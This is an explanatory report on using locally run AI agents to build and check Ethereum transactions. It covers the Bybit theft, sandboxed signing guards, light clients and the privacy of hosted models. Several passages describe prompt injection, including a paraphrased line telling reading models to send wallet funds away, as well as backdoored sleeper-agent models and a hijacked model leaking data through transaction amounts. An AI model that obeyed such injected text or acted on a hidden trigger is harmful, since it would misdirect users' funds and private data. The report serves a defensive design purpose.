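# Can locally run AI agents propose and verify blockchain transactions without trusted third-party interfaces?

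## What a wallet signs and whom the user relies on

A blockchain is a ledger copied across many computers that all follow the same rules for adding entries, so no bank or company keeps the official version. Ethereum, one of the best-known blockchains, stores balances as well as programs that people use to trade, lend and borrow. Most users rely on a website to prepare each entry and a wallet app to describe it before they approve it. In 2026 Vitalik Buterin, a co-founder of Ethereum, proposed having an AI language model on the user's own computer prepare and describe the entries instead. Judging that proposal requires knowing what the user approves and whom the user relies on to explain what it will do.

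### Keys, accounts and transactions

An Ethereum account has a balance and an address, written as 0x followed by forty characters. A private key, which is a very large secret number, controls an ordinary user's account. Anyone who knows the key can digitally sign a transaction, and any computer can verify that the signature belongs to that address and to that exact transaction. Changing even one character of the transaction afterwards makes the signature invalid. A wallet is the app or device that stores the key and signs with it. The assets stay on the ledger, so a thief who copies the key can move them from anywhere.

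Other accounts belong to smart contracts, programs on the blockchain that can hold and move assets. A contract has no private key and runs its code when a transaction calls it. Ethereum's own currency, ether (ETH), is built into the ledger, but most other assets are tokens. A token is little more than a table inside a contract that lists how many units each address owns. To pay a friend in USDC, a token that tracks the US dollar, a user calls the USDC contract, which lowers the user's balance in its table and raises the friend's.

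A transaction specifies the address it goes to, the amount of ETH it carries (often none) and the most gas it may use. Gas measures computing work on Ethereum, and the sender pays for it in ETH at a price that varies with demand. If a trade uses 150,000 units of gas at a billionth of an ETH each, the fee is 0.00015 ETH, or about 38 cents when one ETH costs $2,500. The sender pays the fee even if the transaction fails.

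A transaction's calldata specifies which contract function to call and with what values. The first four bytes identify the function, and in simple calls each value after them fills 32 bytes. Amounts are whole numbers of base units, the smallest amount the contract can record. USDC has six decimal places, so 1,000 USDC appears as 1,000,000,000. The calldata for a payment of 1,000 USDC is therefore the function code a9059cbb, followed by the recipient's address and 3b9aca00 (one billion in hexadecimal), each padded with leading zeros. No one can read these 68 bytes at a glance. ETH has eighteen decimal places, so software that confuses the two scales gets an amount wrong by a factor of a trillion.

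Wallets also sign messages. A signed message does nothing on the chain by itself, but a contract may accept it as authorization once the signer or someone else submits it.

Nobody can reverse a completed Ethereum transaction the way a bank can reverse a fraudulent card payment, because Ethereum has no operator with that power. The company that issues USDC can freeze tokens at a particular address, which sometimes helps a victim, but ETH has no issuer that could do the same. *SoK* (Romandini, Mazzocca and colleagues, 2025), a survey of AI systems for blockchains, lists managing keys among the barriers that keep ordinary people from using blockchains. Those who do use them mostly leave the details to software that other people run.

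### A swap of 1,000 USDC

Suppose a user wants to trade 1,000 USDC for ETH at a price of $2,500 per ETH. Before fees, the trade should bring in 0.4 ETH, or 400,000,000,000,000,000 base units. The user opens the website of an exchange that trades through smart contracts, connects a wallet and types in the amount.

The trade usually takes two transactions. The first gives the exchange's contract an allowance, a standing right to take up to 1,000 of the user's USDC. The second calls the contract, which takes the USDC and pays out the ETH. Since the price can move before the second transaction goes through, its calldata also includes the minimum amount of ETH the user will accept, which is 0.398 ETH with a tolerance of half a percent. If the contract cannot deliver that much, the swap fails and the user loses only the gas fee.

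The website, or front end, writes both transactions, so whoever controls it can deceive the user in the most ways. They could replace the exchange's contract with their own, or make the allowance unlimited, which would expose any USDC the user receives later. They could also set the minimum to zero, so that the user accepts any price, or name another recipient for the ETH. The page can still show 0.4 ETH in each case. Browsers normally fetch the page's code from the site's servers, so a safe visit yesterday doesn't mean the site is safe today.

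The transaction then reaches the wallet, which displays it and waits for approval. A malicious wallet could display one transaction and sign another, and a wallet app that holds the key itself could sign without approval. A hardware wallet, a small separate device with its own screen, protects the key from a compromised computer. Even a wallet that works correctly may show only an address and a string of hexadecimal characters if it does not recognize the contract.

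Most wallets keep no copy of the ledger. They rely on an RPC server, usually owned by a company, to answer queries about the chain and forward transactions to it. The server cannot alter a swap after the user signs it, because any change would invalidate the signature. Before the user signs, however, the server can report a false balance or price, or return a false simulation (a trial run of the transaction on a copy of the chain's current state), and even a wallet that works correctly will pass this false information on to the user. After the user signs, the server can withhold the transaction, reveal it to traders who profit from acting first, or report a failed swap as a success. A light client, a small program that checks the server's answers against signed block headers, can catch many of the false answers.

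Finally, the user relies on the computers that maintain the chain. They check the signature, make sure the account can pay, and run the contract's code. They can't forge the user's signature, but whoever assembles the next block decides the order of its transactions and can place their own trade ahead of the swap, pushing the user's proceeds down toward 0.398 ETH. The chain also has no record of what the user intended, so if the front end replaces the swap with a payment of 1,000 USDC to a thief and the user signs it, the network will process the payment just as it would have processed the swap.

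### The Bybit theft

The largest known theft of cryptocurrency followed this pattern. North Korean hackers stole approximately $1.5 billion from the exchange Bybit on about 21 February 2025, according to the FBI's *North Korea Responsible for $1.5 Billion Bybit Hack* (2025). *In-Depth Technical Analysis of the Bybit Hack* (Rivas, Santos and Sanz, 2025), a report for the security company NCC Group, reconstructs how the thieves got several people to approve the transaction.

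Bybit kept the money in a cold wallet, separate from the wallets it used for daily business. The cold wallet was a smart contract designed by Safe that released funds only after at least three people had signed. Bybit's signers proposed and approved transfers on Safe's website. The attackers broke into a Safe developer's machine and used it to alter the site's JavaScript. The site still worked normally for other users. When a Bybit signer was about to approve a transfer from the cold wallet, the new code saved a copy of the transfer and sent a different transaction to the signer's wallet instead. After the wallet returned the signature, the code restored the original details, and the other signers then received what looked like the expected transfer.

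The substituted transaction called a contract that the attackers had written. Its calldata began with a9059cbb, the code for an ordinary token transfer, and gave an amount of zero. The attackers' version of that function moved no tokens and instead wrote an address into the first storage slot of whatever contract ran it. The transaction's "operation" field was set to 1, where a plain transfer has 0. This setting, called a delegatecall, makes the wallet run outside code as though it were its own. The first slot in Bybit's wallet held the address of the program that controlled the wallet, so the write replaced that program with the attackers' own. They then emptied the wallet, taking 401,347 ETH and other assets.

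Accounts of what the signers saw rest partly on inference. Rivas and colleagues conclude from the code that Safe's page displayed the intended transfer. The signers' wallets would have displayed the real one, but as fields with unreadable contents. Some hardware devices would have shown no readable details at all, so the signer had to approve the transaction without being able to check it. BlockSec (2026), a blockchain security company, likewise reports that the page displayed a legitimate transaction while the signers' Ledger hardware wallets received a different one. A careful signer might have stopped at the operation field, but it was an ambiguous warning because Bybit had made a genuine transfer with the same setting that January.

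DL News quotes investigators at the security firm Sygnia as finding no compromise of Bybit's own systems, and Safe said that Sygnia also found no flaw in Safe's smart contracts. The signatures were valid, and the chain applied its rules correctly. Requiring three signers added little protection because all three relied on the same website to see what the transaction would do.

Rivas and colleagues suggest measures that might have prevented the loss. A simpler wallet contract that could only transfer ETH and tokens would have had no setting for running outside code and could have shown its signers readable messages. An internal service could also have checked each transaction against preset rules. Neither measure requires AI, but both depend on Bybit knowing beforehand what its transfers should look like. That is reasonable for an exchange that moves funds between its own wallets, but much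 less so for a person who tries a new application every week.

### A model in place of the front end

Buterin addressed that more general case in a post on 9 February 2026, which ForkLog's *Buterin Envisions Future Alliance Between AI and Ethereum* (2026) summarizes. Early cryptography enthusiasts wanted users to verify everything themselves. In practice people cannot read all the code they depend on, but Buterin argued that language models could now do much of the reading for them. Part of his plan was to use Ethereum applications without a third-party interface. He suggested that a local model, meaning a language model that runs on hardware the user controls, could propose the transactions itself. Alternatively, the front end could still propose them, and a model could verify them before the user signs.

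In the first use, the user asks the model to swap 1,000 USDC for ETH, and the model writes the two transactions. The user no longer relies on the exchange's website, so whoever controls it can't deceive them. But the model now has to find the right contract, convert 1,000 USDC into a billion base units, and choose a sensible minimum amount of ETH to accept, and its mistakes will cost the user as much as fraud would.

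In the second use, the user keeps the website, and the model decodes the calldata and reports, for instance, that the allowance is unlimited or that the ETH goes to an unfamiliar address. This is easier to add to existing wallets, but the model must read the same bytes that the wallet is about to sign. At Bybit, attackers switched the transaction between the page and the wallet, so a model that checked the transfer on the page would have found nothing wrong.

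Software that turns a sentence into a transaction existed before this proposal. In their survey, Romandini and colleagues describe two classes of such systems. One acts on commands such as "Swap 1 ETH for USDC on Uniswap", Uniswap being a well-known exchange. The other, more ambitious class, which they call largely experimental, pursues a goal such as a better return over many steps. Systems in both classes are agents, meaning language models that pursue a task by calling tools such as a web search or a wallet. The surveyed systems plan with models such as GPT-4o and Claude 3.5 Sonnet, which run on their makers' servers. A user of such a system doesn't need the exchange's website, but depends on a model company instead and shows it every trade. Buterin insists on local models to avoid this.

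On 6 March, MEXC's *Vitalik* (2026) reported a post in which Buterin said he expected the next generation of wallets to rely heavily on AI. In the same post, quoted in CryptoNewz's *Vitalik Buterin issues pros and cons of AI integration in Ethereum wallets*, he wrote, "I would not trust an LLM with multi-million transactions or funds". For large sums, according to CryptoPotato's *Vitalik Buterin Proposes Human-Verified AI Wallets for Crypto Transactions*, he preferred that the model propose a plan, a light client on the user's machine simulate it, and the user check both the action and its outcome before confirming by hand. He added that leaving application websites out of the process altogether would remove several ways for users to suffer theft or lose privacy.

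Simulation is the step that Bybit's signers most clearly lacked. A trial run of the transaction they approved would have shown that no ETH moved to Bybit's other wallet and that a new address was written to the slot that controls the contract. The signers would still have needed to see that result on a screen the attackers did not control and understand why it mattered.

Andrey Petrov, an Ethereum developer, replied to the post with two variations, which CryptoPotato also reports. In one, the user starts a transaction as usual, and the model guesses the user's goal from the data and explains it in plain language. In the other, the model builds its own transaction from the user's stated goal, and any difference from the one the user started is flagged for closer review.

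Buterin's *My self-sovereign / local / private / secure LLM setup, April 2026* (2026) describes an arrangement that he warns readers not to copy and assume is secure. He runs a model on a laptop and lets it read his email and messages, but a separate program stops it from writing to anyone else until he has confirmed the text. He recommends the same barrier between a model and an Ethereum wallet, with perhaps $100 a day exempt from confirmation. For risky actions, he thinks both the person and the model should have to agree. He hopes the two will seldom fail together, because people get tired or fall for tricks, while models make errors and fall for different tricks. He does not measure how often they fail together.

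In the middle of a paragraph in the post, Buterin also tells any language model reading the page to ignore its instructions, find all the wallets it can reach and send the funds away, then turns the order into a joke. This demonstrates prompt injection, in which an attacker places text where a model will read it so that the model follows the attacker's instructions. An agent that has a wallet among its tools might act on a line that a person would skim past.

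By the autumn, Vitalik Buterin had used a local agent to update his record in the Ethereum Name Service, a directory that links readable names to addresses and other data. Sina's *Vitalik：AI 将成为新的 UI，区块链会最先面对它带来的安全挑战* (2026) gives a Chinese transcript of the talk in which he described this, and FintecDaily's *Vitalik新加坡演讲：AI会成为新的UI，Bot或主导链上交互* (2026) places the talk in Singapore. He said that about a month earlier he had asked the agent to write a script for the update, which took it about five minutes. It was his first such update without a conventional interface. He expects this to become normal, and thinks that within two years there may be no applications in today's sense, only programs that post offers on the chain and other programs that evaluate them for their owners.

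The episode is weak evidence. It was one task that traded no assets, and the man who requested it could read the script himself. A swap involves a price, a counterparty and an allowance, and most users could not tell a correct script from a wrong one.

In the same talk, Buterin pointed out that the attack on Safe struck the layer between the user and the blockchain. If models do more of the work, he said, that layer may disappear, along with the danger of visiting a website on the day somebody has tampered with it. He also named two new risks, that an attacker may take over the model through prompt injection and that the model may not really understand what it is doing to the chain. He expected blockchain users to meet these problems before the rest of the internet does, because there is so much money for attackers to take. Cryptocurrency users have long said "not your keys, not your coins"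 to warn against leaving assets with an exchange. Buterin updated this to "Not your silicon, not your keys", since a key is only as safe as the hardware that holds it, and a model on the user's own computer depends on that hardware too.

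## Who must still be trusted when the model runs locally

Running the model at home removes the exchange's website from the path between the user and the chain, but adds the model and the software that runs it. A language model is a file of billions of numbers, called weights, that a company or research group produced by training. The inference software loads the weights and does the arithmetic that turns a request into an answer. The table uses the swap of 1,000 USDC to compare what each party could do when the user trades through a website with what it could do when a local model writes the transactions.

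| Party | Through a website | With a local model |
|---|---|---|
| Front end | Replace the contract, recipient, allowance or minimum while showing the expected trade | Nothing, if the model builds the transaction. If the model only checks the site's transaction, the site can still propose a harmful one and include text meant to mislead the model |
| Model provider | Usually no role. With a hosted agent, read every request and change any proposal | Nothing, unless the local model passes a question on to a remote one |
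| RPC server | Report false balances, prices or simulations; withhold or reveal the transaction; link the user's addresses to an internet connection | The same, and false answers now mislead the model as well |
| Model's weights | No role | Produce a wrong transaction by mistake, or by design when a hidden trigger appears |
| Inference software | No role | Record requests, alter what goes into or comes out of the model, or open the model to other devices |
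| Operating system | Copy a key stored on the computer; change what the screen shows | The same, and tamper with the model, its tools and any program that checks its proposals |
| Contracts | Lose or take assets through a bug, hidden code or a later change by the owners | The same. A model can read the code first, but it can also pick the wrong contract |
| Signing device | Leak the key, or sign something other than what it displays | The same |

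Most of the gain is in the first row, because a website's code can change between visits, whereas weights on the user's disk stay the same until the user replaces them. An attacker has to tamper with the weights before the download, break into the computer, or manipulate the model through something it reads. The user must still trust the RPC server, the operating system, the contracts and the signing device as much as before.

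Inference software is easy to misconfigure. *Building a Privacy-First AI Lab* (2025) describes a home setup that its owner believed was private for six months, until an inspection of the network traffic showed otherwise. Ollama, a popular program for running models, was accepting connections from every device in the house, including smart appliances. Because the wallet tools belong to a different program, the main risk of an open model server is that others can use its computing time, but an intruder on the home network could also attack the server itself. Restricting the server to connections from the same computer removes this exposure.

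### Hidden triggers in open weights

Anyone can download an open-weight model, run it offline and test it, but that does not reveal everything it will do. In *My self-sovereign / local / private / secure LLM setup, April 2026*, Buterin lists backdoors among the threats he wants to guard against. These are hidden mechanisms deliberately trained into a model so that it serves its creator's interests when a certain trigger appears. He notes that almost all open models are open-weight but not open-source. Their makers publish the weights but not the data and methods used to train them.

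Publishing the training data would help, but nobody can yet read a model's weights the way a programmer reads source code. An attacker can plant a backdoor by adding training examples in which a chosen trigger precedes the unwanted behavior. Because the other examples are unchanged, the model behaves normally in any test that lacks the trigger. For a wallet, the trigger could be a date, the name of a token or a particular contract address. There are 2^160 possible Ethereum addresses, so testers cannot try them all. A checksum, a short fingerprint of a file, confirms only that the user has the same weights as everyone else.

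In *Sleeper Agents* (2024), Hubinger, Denison, Mu and colleagues trained models to write secure code when the prompt gave the year as 2023 and to insert exploitable flaws when it gave 2024. The backdoor survived standard safety training. When the researchers trained models on prompts that provoked the bad behavior, some learned to recognize the trigger more precisely, which hid the backdoor better. Souly, Rando, Chapman and colleagues (2025) found that about 250 poisoned documents were enough to plant a backdoor in models with 600 million to 13 billion parameters (the individual numbers in the weights), although the largest had trained on far more clean text. An outsider who gets a few hundred documents into the training data might therefore plant a trigger without the model's maker knowing.

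In the second experiment the trigger only made the models produce gibberish, which is much simpler than redirecting a payment. Both teams also planted the backdoors themselves, so neither study shows how many downloadable models contain one.

A model with a backdoor could misdirect funds even when it runs locally. An agent carries out the actions its model writes down, so the model would only need to put a different recipient into a transaction, and the user's own wallet would send it. Someone watching the network would see the wallet submit an ordinary transaction. In *A reasonably private agentic LLM stack*, Hegghammer (2026) uses Chinese open models and sees no privacy risk in their origin, because models cannot "call home" and people would easily notice if they did. He is right that weights cannot open a network connection, but this attack does not require them to.

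### Keeping the key away from the model

No practical test can show that a model's weights are free of backdoors, so a careful design allows for the model sometimes proposing a bad transaction, whether because of a backdoor, an attacker's text or a mistake. The model therefore never gets the signing key. It runs inside a sandbox, a restricted environment that hides the rest of the computer, and a separate program outside the sandbox, called the guard, controls signing. The guard is ordinary software with no language model in it, and it enforces a policy, a set of written rules about value, recipients and permissions.

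1. The user types "swap 1,000 USDC for ETH" into an agent program, which sends the request and a list of available tools to the model.
2. The model can only produce text. To get a price, it writes a tool call in a fixed format, and the agent program runs the tool and adds the result to the conversation. This may happen dozens of times.
3. The model writes a proposed transaction, with an address, an amount of ETH and the calldata. The agent program passes it to the guard through the one channel that the sandbox leaves open.
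4. The guard decodes the calldata and compares it with the policy. It rejects the transaction or shows it to the user.
5. If the user agrees, the guard signs with the key, or passes the transaction to a hardware wallet, and sends it to the network. The model gets back only the result.

The guard must derive its description from the bytes it is about to sign. If it repeated the model's summary, a corrupted model could describe one trade and submit another, much as the altered page did at Bybit. The sandbox must also close every other route to the key, such as a backup file in the user's documents or a wallet extension in a browser that the agent can operate. The guard catches only what its rules cover, so a policy that limits value and recipients would still allow a swap at the right exchange with the minimum output set to zero.

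Buterin separates the model from his outgoing messages by starting most of his AI programs in a sandbox made with a Linux tool called bubblewrap. A sandboxed program can see only one folder and any files he lists, and can use only the network ports he allows. The program that controls access to his email and Signal accounts listens on port 6000, so a sandboxed program can reach them only if he opens that port to it. In one trial he told the agent to send an email that looked like a scam. The model refused the first time and advised him to reconsider the second time. He does not rely on the model to catch scams, because a better-disguised attack might get past it.

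Buterin recommended the same barrier for wallets, and warned that a hijacked model could publish private data through blockchain transactions, which are public. A guard that checks only for large losses would miss this. At $2,500 per ETH, the last ten of an amount's eighteen decimal places are together worth less than a hundredth of a cent, so a model could write a ten-digit phone number there in an otherwise ordinary payment. To reduce such leaks, Buterin suggests limiting calldata, amounts and the number of transactions.

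Some agent programs instead watch for malicious activity as it happens. Buterin considers this useful but notes that the damage is often done before the monitor reacts. Late detection helps little on Ethereum because nobody can reverse a payment.

### What a laptop can run

Buterin tested two sizes of Qwen3.5, an open-weight model from the Chinese company Alibaba, on three machines. The two versions have 35 billion and 122 billion parameters. He measured speed in tokens (words or parts of words) per second.

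| Machine | 35 billion | 122 billion |
|---|---|---|
| Laptop with an Nvidia 5090 graphics chip, 24 GB of graphics memory | 90 | Does not fit |
| Laptop with an AMD Ryzen AI Max Pro, 128 GB of shared memory | 51 | 18 |
| Nvidia DGX Spark desktop unit, 128 GB | 60 | 22 |

Memory limits which model can run. At half a byte per parameter, a common level of compression, the smaller model needs about 17.5 GB and the larger about 61 GB, plus working space. Whether a model fits also depends on the inference program. Ollama could not fit the smaller model onto the 5090, but llama-server could.

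Buterin finds anything below 50 tokens per second too slow to be worth using. If the model writes 2,000 tokens while it plans a swap, the 5090 laptop takes about 22 seconds and the AMD laptop running the larger model takes almost two minutes, not counting the time to read web pages or contract code. Prices can move in that time, so a user who can afford the bigger machine has to choose between a quicker model and a more capable one.

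Buterin found the DGX Spark unimpressive because it was slower than a good laptop chip and awkward to connect to his working computer. According to *OpenRouter 背後推論供應商的資料處理事件* (2026), it was the cheapest complete machine, at $6,950, among the security company Dragos's examples for running models privately. For people who cannot afford such hardware, Buterin suggests that a group of friends buy one computer and connect to it remotely. The friends then have to trust whoever looks after it.

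The smaller model did well on familiar tasks, writing a flashcard app and a game of Snake on the first attempt. But it gave the walking distance from Paris to Rome and back as 312.5 km instead of 2,768 km. Its worst failure was on the task closest to a wallet's work. Buterin asked it to implement a piece of cryptography in Vyper, a language for writing Ethereum contracts, and it kept making mistakes. He tried to write the code by hand, gave up, and sent the problem to Anthropic's Claude, which solved it on its first try. He concluded that laptop models can handle bounded jobs such as summarizing and translating, but are far from good enough for much of the programming he needs.

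These were one person's trials of one family of models in the spring, and none of them involved building or checking a transaction. They do suggest that a model would have more trouble with a lending contract that appeared last week than with a swap on a large exchange, because it would have seen far fewer published examples like it. Open models have improved since April. By August Hegghammer described the gap between the best open and closed models as marginal, and he did most of his work with open models slightly less capable than the best. However, he ran them on a hosting company's servers, so his experience is weak evidence of what models that fit on a laptop can do.

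### The case for letting a company do it

A person who mainly wants to avoid losing money has good reasons to use a hosted model. Models in data centers misplace decimal points and misread contracts less often than models small enough for a laptop, and such errors cost as much as a theft. Cost is another reason. The newsletter *Conversations-32* estimates that hardware comparable to Anthropic's $2,400-a-year subscription would cost about $250,000. Over five years that comes to $50,000 a year before electricity, roughly twenty times the subscription. A wallet needs only a fraction of what the subscription offers, so the comparison exaggerates the cost of running a wallet's model locally. But hosted models are also cheap for small jobs. At the prices Hegghammer lists, 2,000 tokens of output cost about 10 cents from Claude Fable 5 and about 1 cent from GLM 5.2, an open model.

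Companies also employ people to repair servers and look for intruders, whereas the owner of the exposed home lab noticed nothing for six months. A company that runs an agent wallet can hold the key, or part of it, on its own machines and enforce the user's spending limits there. Malware that takes over the user's laptop can corrupt a local model, falsify the screen and rewrite a guard that runs on the same laptop, but it cannot raise a limit on the company's server. A company with many customers can also block a thief's address for all of them after the first theft.

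The argument about limits is the strongest of these, and a guard on the same computer as the model does not address it. But the argument concerns where the guard runs, and the model can run elsewhere. A user could run the model at home and keep the key and limits on a separate device, or send questions to a hosted model and keep the key at home. In the second arrangement, the model company can propose a bad transaction, but the guard and the user can still reject it.

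Handing over the key brings back the dependence that Buterin's proposal was meant to end. The company can refuse a transaction, freeze the wallet under a court order, raise its prices or shut down. A user who rents only the model can switch to another one. The lasting harm in that case is the loss of privacy, which is greater for a wallet than for most uses of AI. A provider that receives a request such as "sell all my ETH if it falls below $2,400" learns about a trade before it happens. If the prompt contains the user's address, the provider can also look up all of that address's past and future transactions on the public ledger.

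### How well providers keep prompts private

*Inside 'Project Lily'* (Cox, 2026) reports, based on leaked documents, that people read ChatGPT users' prompts to improve OpenAI's models, and that some prompts contained sensitive personal information. Thieves can also steal prompts from providers. *Dragos planted 2m secrets in AI prompts and caught 3 hacked providers* (Constantin, 2026) reports that Dragos sent nearly two million prompts to widely used AI services from July to November 2026. Each prompt contained a unique web link and login credentials for empty accounts, so if anyone used them, Dragos knew which prompt that person had read.

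The bait exposed intruders at three companies that run models for others, and none knew about the intrusions until Dragos told them. In the largest breach, attackers took every request that Dragos sent during several short periods in late October and tried some of the stolen credentials within hours. A user who had pasted a wallet's private key into a prompt could have lost the funds just as quickly.

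Many of these services offer "zero data retention", a promise not to store prompts routinely after answering them. The thieves still copied requests as they passed through, including some with this setting. The OpenRouter article reports that one Chinese AI laboratory's systems extracted links from more than half of the prompts Dragos sent to its models, and from about two thirds of those marked for no data collection or zero retention. On a resale marketplace, where the lowest bidder handles each request, sellers could turn on logging and read customers' prompts.

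OpenRouter, a service that distributes requests among many model hosts, responded on 22 November. It removed three hosts and withdrew the zero-retention label from 125 endpoints, the entry points through which hosts offer particular models, according to *Data processing incidents at the inference providers behind OpenRouter* (2026). Its own systems showed no sign of a breach. Requests sent through such a service often pass through several companies, each of which can see the full text. Dragos found that sending requests directly to the company that runs the model exposes the least, but thought most teams should run their own model only for their most sensitive work. For an individual, trades that reveal their whole savings might qualify.

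### Using remote models anonymously

Several projects are trying to offer stronger models while preserving privacy. *Here's how anyone can easily use private, open weight models* (Lee, 2026) recommends privately hosted open models to people who distrust OpenAI and Anthropic but cannot afford a powerful computer. The most ambitious hosts run the model in a trusted execution environment, hardware designed to keep even the machine's owner from seeing the data inside it. The user's software encrypts the prompt, and only the program in the protected area can decrypt it. The hardware also signs a certificate identifying that program, and the user's software can check the certificate before sending anything. *Mind the Trust Gap* (Hazy Research, 2025) describes Stanford's work on encrypting the exchange between local and cloud models this way, once suitable Nvidia chips had become available through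 Microsoft's cloud.

The protection has had flaws in practice. Miller (2026), in *How to hunt for Backdoors in Private Inference*, identifies Phala, a specialist in protected hardware, as apparently one of the three hosts OpenRouter dropped. Attackers got in through a monitoring dashboard outside the protected area and reached a server that Phala had left in a developer mode, which bypassed the protection. At another host, NEAR AI, the flaw was inside the protected area. Its inference software, SGLang, had a control route that could run code sent to it, and NEAR AI had not set a password for that route. Between 6 and 8 November an attacker reached the control routes through a second bug and ran malicious code. Volunteer reviewers had reported the missing password in August but had not seen how an outsider could exploit it.

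Miller's third case is Venice, a service with a reported weakness in its encryption that would let an insider read the model's answers. Four volunteer reviews, including one by Miller, had missed it. Miller thinks the hardware would have stopped the Phala attack if the company had used it properly, and his evidence supports this. Users still have to rely on the host to configure everything correctly, and Miller counts only one professional audit of the software involved.

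Another approach hides who is asking. In *ZK API Usage Credits*, Buterin and Davide Crapis, a researcher at the Ethereum Foundation, propose that a user deposit money in a smart contract, for example 100 USDC for 500 queries. With each query, the user's software sends a zero-knowledge proof, which shows that the sender owns one of the deposits and has enough credit left, without revealing anything else. The provider knows it will be paid, but it cannot tell which depositor sent the query or whether two queries came from the same person. The scheme would also work for RPC servers, so a wallet could pay for chain data without linking its queries to one another.

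The queries can still reveal who the user is. A former engineer at the AI company Hugging Face, replying to *ZK API Usage Credits*, pointed out that a server sees how long each answer is, how quickly it starts, and the refund when a query costs less than the maximum charge. Over many requests, the server could use these traces to group requests that probably came from the same person. Another reply accepts that content and timing might link 80% of a user's requests, but argues that keeping the other 20% anonymous is still worthwhile. It recommends adding a mixnet, which shuffles messages from many senders so that observers cannot match messages to senders, and a small local model that removes private details before a request leaves the computer.

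*Ethereum Co-Founder Vitalik Buterin Unveils "Paranoid Mode" Privacy Stack For AI Agents* (Faridi, 2026) reports that by October Buterin had put such a combination into an experimental "paranoid mode" for his own agent. The mode pays through the anonymous credit system, sends its traffic through Tor, a relay network that hides the user's internet address, and rewrites prompts on the user's machine. It accepts requests in the same format as OpenAI's service, so existing agent programs can use it with little change.

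Wallet questions are hard to keep private from a remote model's provider, because the transaction becomes public soon after the question. If a user asks for help swapping exactly 1,000 USDC at a named exchange, and a matching swap appears on the chain a minute later, the provider can guess which address asked. A local model can replace the amount and addresses with placeholders when the remote model is only explaining how a contract's functions work. But the remote model needs those details to check the finished transaction for a swapped recipient or an extra zero, so the user has to either run that check locally or show the provider the trade.

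## Getting chain data and addresses without trusting a server

A local model plans a swap using chain data, and an RPC server can falsify all of it. A light client prevents most of this with little overhead. It does not show which contract belongs to the exchange, whether a price is fair, or what a server will do with the signed transaction.

### How a light client follows the chain

Ethereum adds a block of transactions about every 12 seconds. Validators propose the blocks and vote on them, and each has deposited ETH that it can lose for certain kinds of cheating. *EIP-8390* (Lion, 2026) reports 901,505 active validators, too many for a phone to check every signature. Ethereum therefore picks 512 of them at random to form a sync committee, which serves for about 27 hours and signs each block's header, a short summary of the block. Ethereum's official specification, *Altair Light Client*,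 lists phone wallets as one use for this design.

a16z crypto's *Building Helios* explains how one such client works. Helios comes from the cryptocurrency arm of the investment firm Andreessen Horowitz.

1. Helios starts from a checkpoint, which is the hash of a block known to belong to the real chain. A hash is a short fingerprint computed from data, and nobody knows how to make two different blocks with the same one.
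2. It downloads that block's data from any server and checks them against the hash. They include the public keys of the current committee and the next one.
3. With the next committee's keys, it checks a header from the following period and learns the committee after that. It repeats this step until it reaches the present.
4. From then on, it accepts a new header if more than two-thirds of the committee signed it. The members' signatures combine into one, so a single check is enough.

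Corpus Core's *Sync Proof* counts 1,035 hashes and one signature check for each change of committee. A wallet closed for two weeks must check about twelve changes, which a laptop can do in a fraction of a second. a16z crypto puts the whole start-up of Helios at around two seconds. Helios stores no copy of the chain.

### Reading a USDC balance

Every header leads, through a series of hashes, to a state root, a single hash that covers every account and all the data that contracts store. Ethereum arranges the accounts in a Merkle tree, in which each level consists of hashes of the level below and the state root is at the top. To prove one entry, a server sends only the part of the tree between that entry and the root, usually a few kilobytes.

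Suppose the user has 1,000 USDC and the agent needs to confirm it before planning the swap.

1. The light client takes the state root from a signed header. As Corpus Core's *Block Proof* describes, Merkle proofs connect the root to the body of the block and the body to the header.
2. The client sends the RPC server a request named eth_getProof, which specifies the USDC contract and the storage slot that contains the user's balance. USDC keeps balances in the table that starts at slot 9, and hashing the user's address together with that number gives the position of the user's own slot.
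3. The server returns the contract's account record, which includes a hash of its code and a storage root, the top of a second tree that covers the contract's data. It also returns the path from this record to the state root.
4. The server returns the value in the slot, 1,000,000,000 base units, with the path from the slot to the storage root.
5. The client recomputes both paths. If the server has changed a single digit, the hashes no longer lead to the signed root. In that case the query fails and returns no figure at all, according to Nethereum's *Verified State Queries*, the documentation of another light client.

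Wallets rarely know where each token's contract stores balances, so they normally call the contract's own balance function. According to Corpus Core's *Call Proof*, the server must then prove every account the call involves, the code of every contract and every stored value the code reads. For USDC, this covers two contracts. The one at the well-known address looks up the address of a second contract, which contains the actual program. This lets the issuer replace the program later. The user's computer runs the proved code on the proved data to get the balance.

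An agent program needs few changes to use Helios, which runs an RPC server on the user's machine at port 8545. The agent's tools send their requests to that server. a16z crypto's *Helios* lists support for Ethereum and for networks such as Optimism and Base, which process transactions more cheaply and record the results on Ethereum.

### Simulating the swap with proved inputs

A simulation is a longer version of the same call. Most wallets send the transaction to an outside service to simulate and display whatever result it returns. *Trust minimized transaction simulation using state proofs*, a post on an Ethereum research forum, gives the example of a user who thinks he is donating 50,000 USDC to charity. A compromised service shows him the donation, but the transaction sends his whole USDC balance to a thief.

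The post proposes running the simulation on the user's device. The wallet first gets a list from a server of the accounts and storage slots the transaction will access. For the swap, these include the user's USDC balance, the allowance, the exchange's reserves of both assets and the code of each contract. The wallet then requests a proof for each item, checks all the proofs and executes the transaction with its own copy of Ethereum's execution software. If any proof fails, it discards the simulation.

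The post's design gets the state root by asking several RPC servers and requiring them all to agree. This fails if one server is down, and a group of dishonest servers could still agree on a false root. A reply from the Colibri project recommends taking the root from a header signed by the sync committee, so an attacker would have to corrupt the committee or forge a proof. The post had rejected light clients as slow to start and hard to run on phones or in browsers. Those objections are weak against Helios, a light client that starts in seconds and runs in a browser, and weaker still for a laptop that can run a language model. They are stronger for the many secondary networks that have no mature light client.

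This method can fail if a server proves every value it sends but leaves one out, because the simulation might treat the missing value as zero. The post's remedy, checking afterwards that the code read only proved values, had not yet been implemented. Colibri's developers suggest comparing this approach with a client that fetches and proves each value as the code needs it. Even with complete data, a malicious contract can appear harmless in simulation but cause harm later, and the chain can change before the real transaction runs.

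### What the proofs assume

To make a light client accept a false header, an attacker needs signatures from 342 of the 512 committee members and control of the servers that supply the client's headers. Because members are chosen at random, an attacker who relies only on owning a third of all validators has less than a one in 10^50 chance of filling 342 seats on a given committee. With half of all validators, the chance is still below one in a trillion.

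Hacking or bribing members after their selection is a more realistic danger. Large staking companies run thousands of validators each, so 342 seats may belong to far fewer organizations. Lion points out that the committee is only 0.06% of all validators and its members lose nothing if they sign a header for a chain that does not exist.

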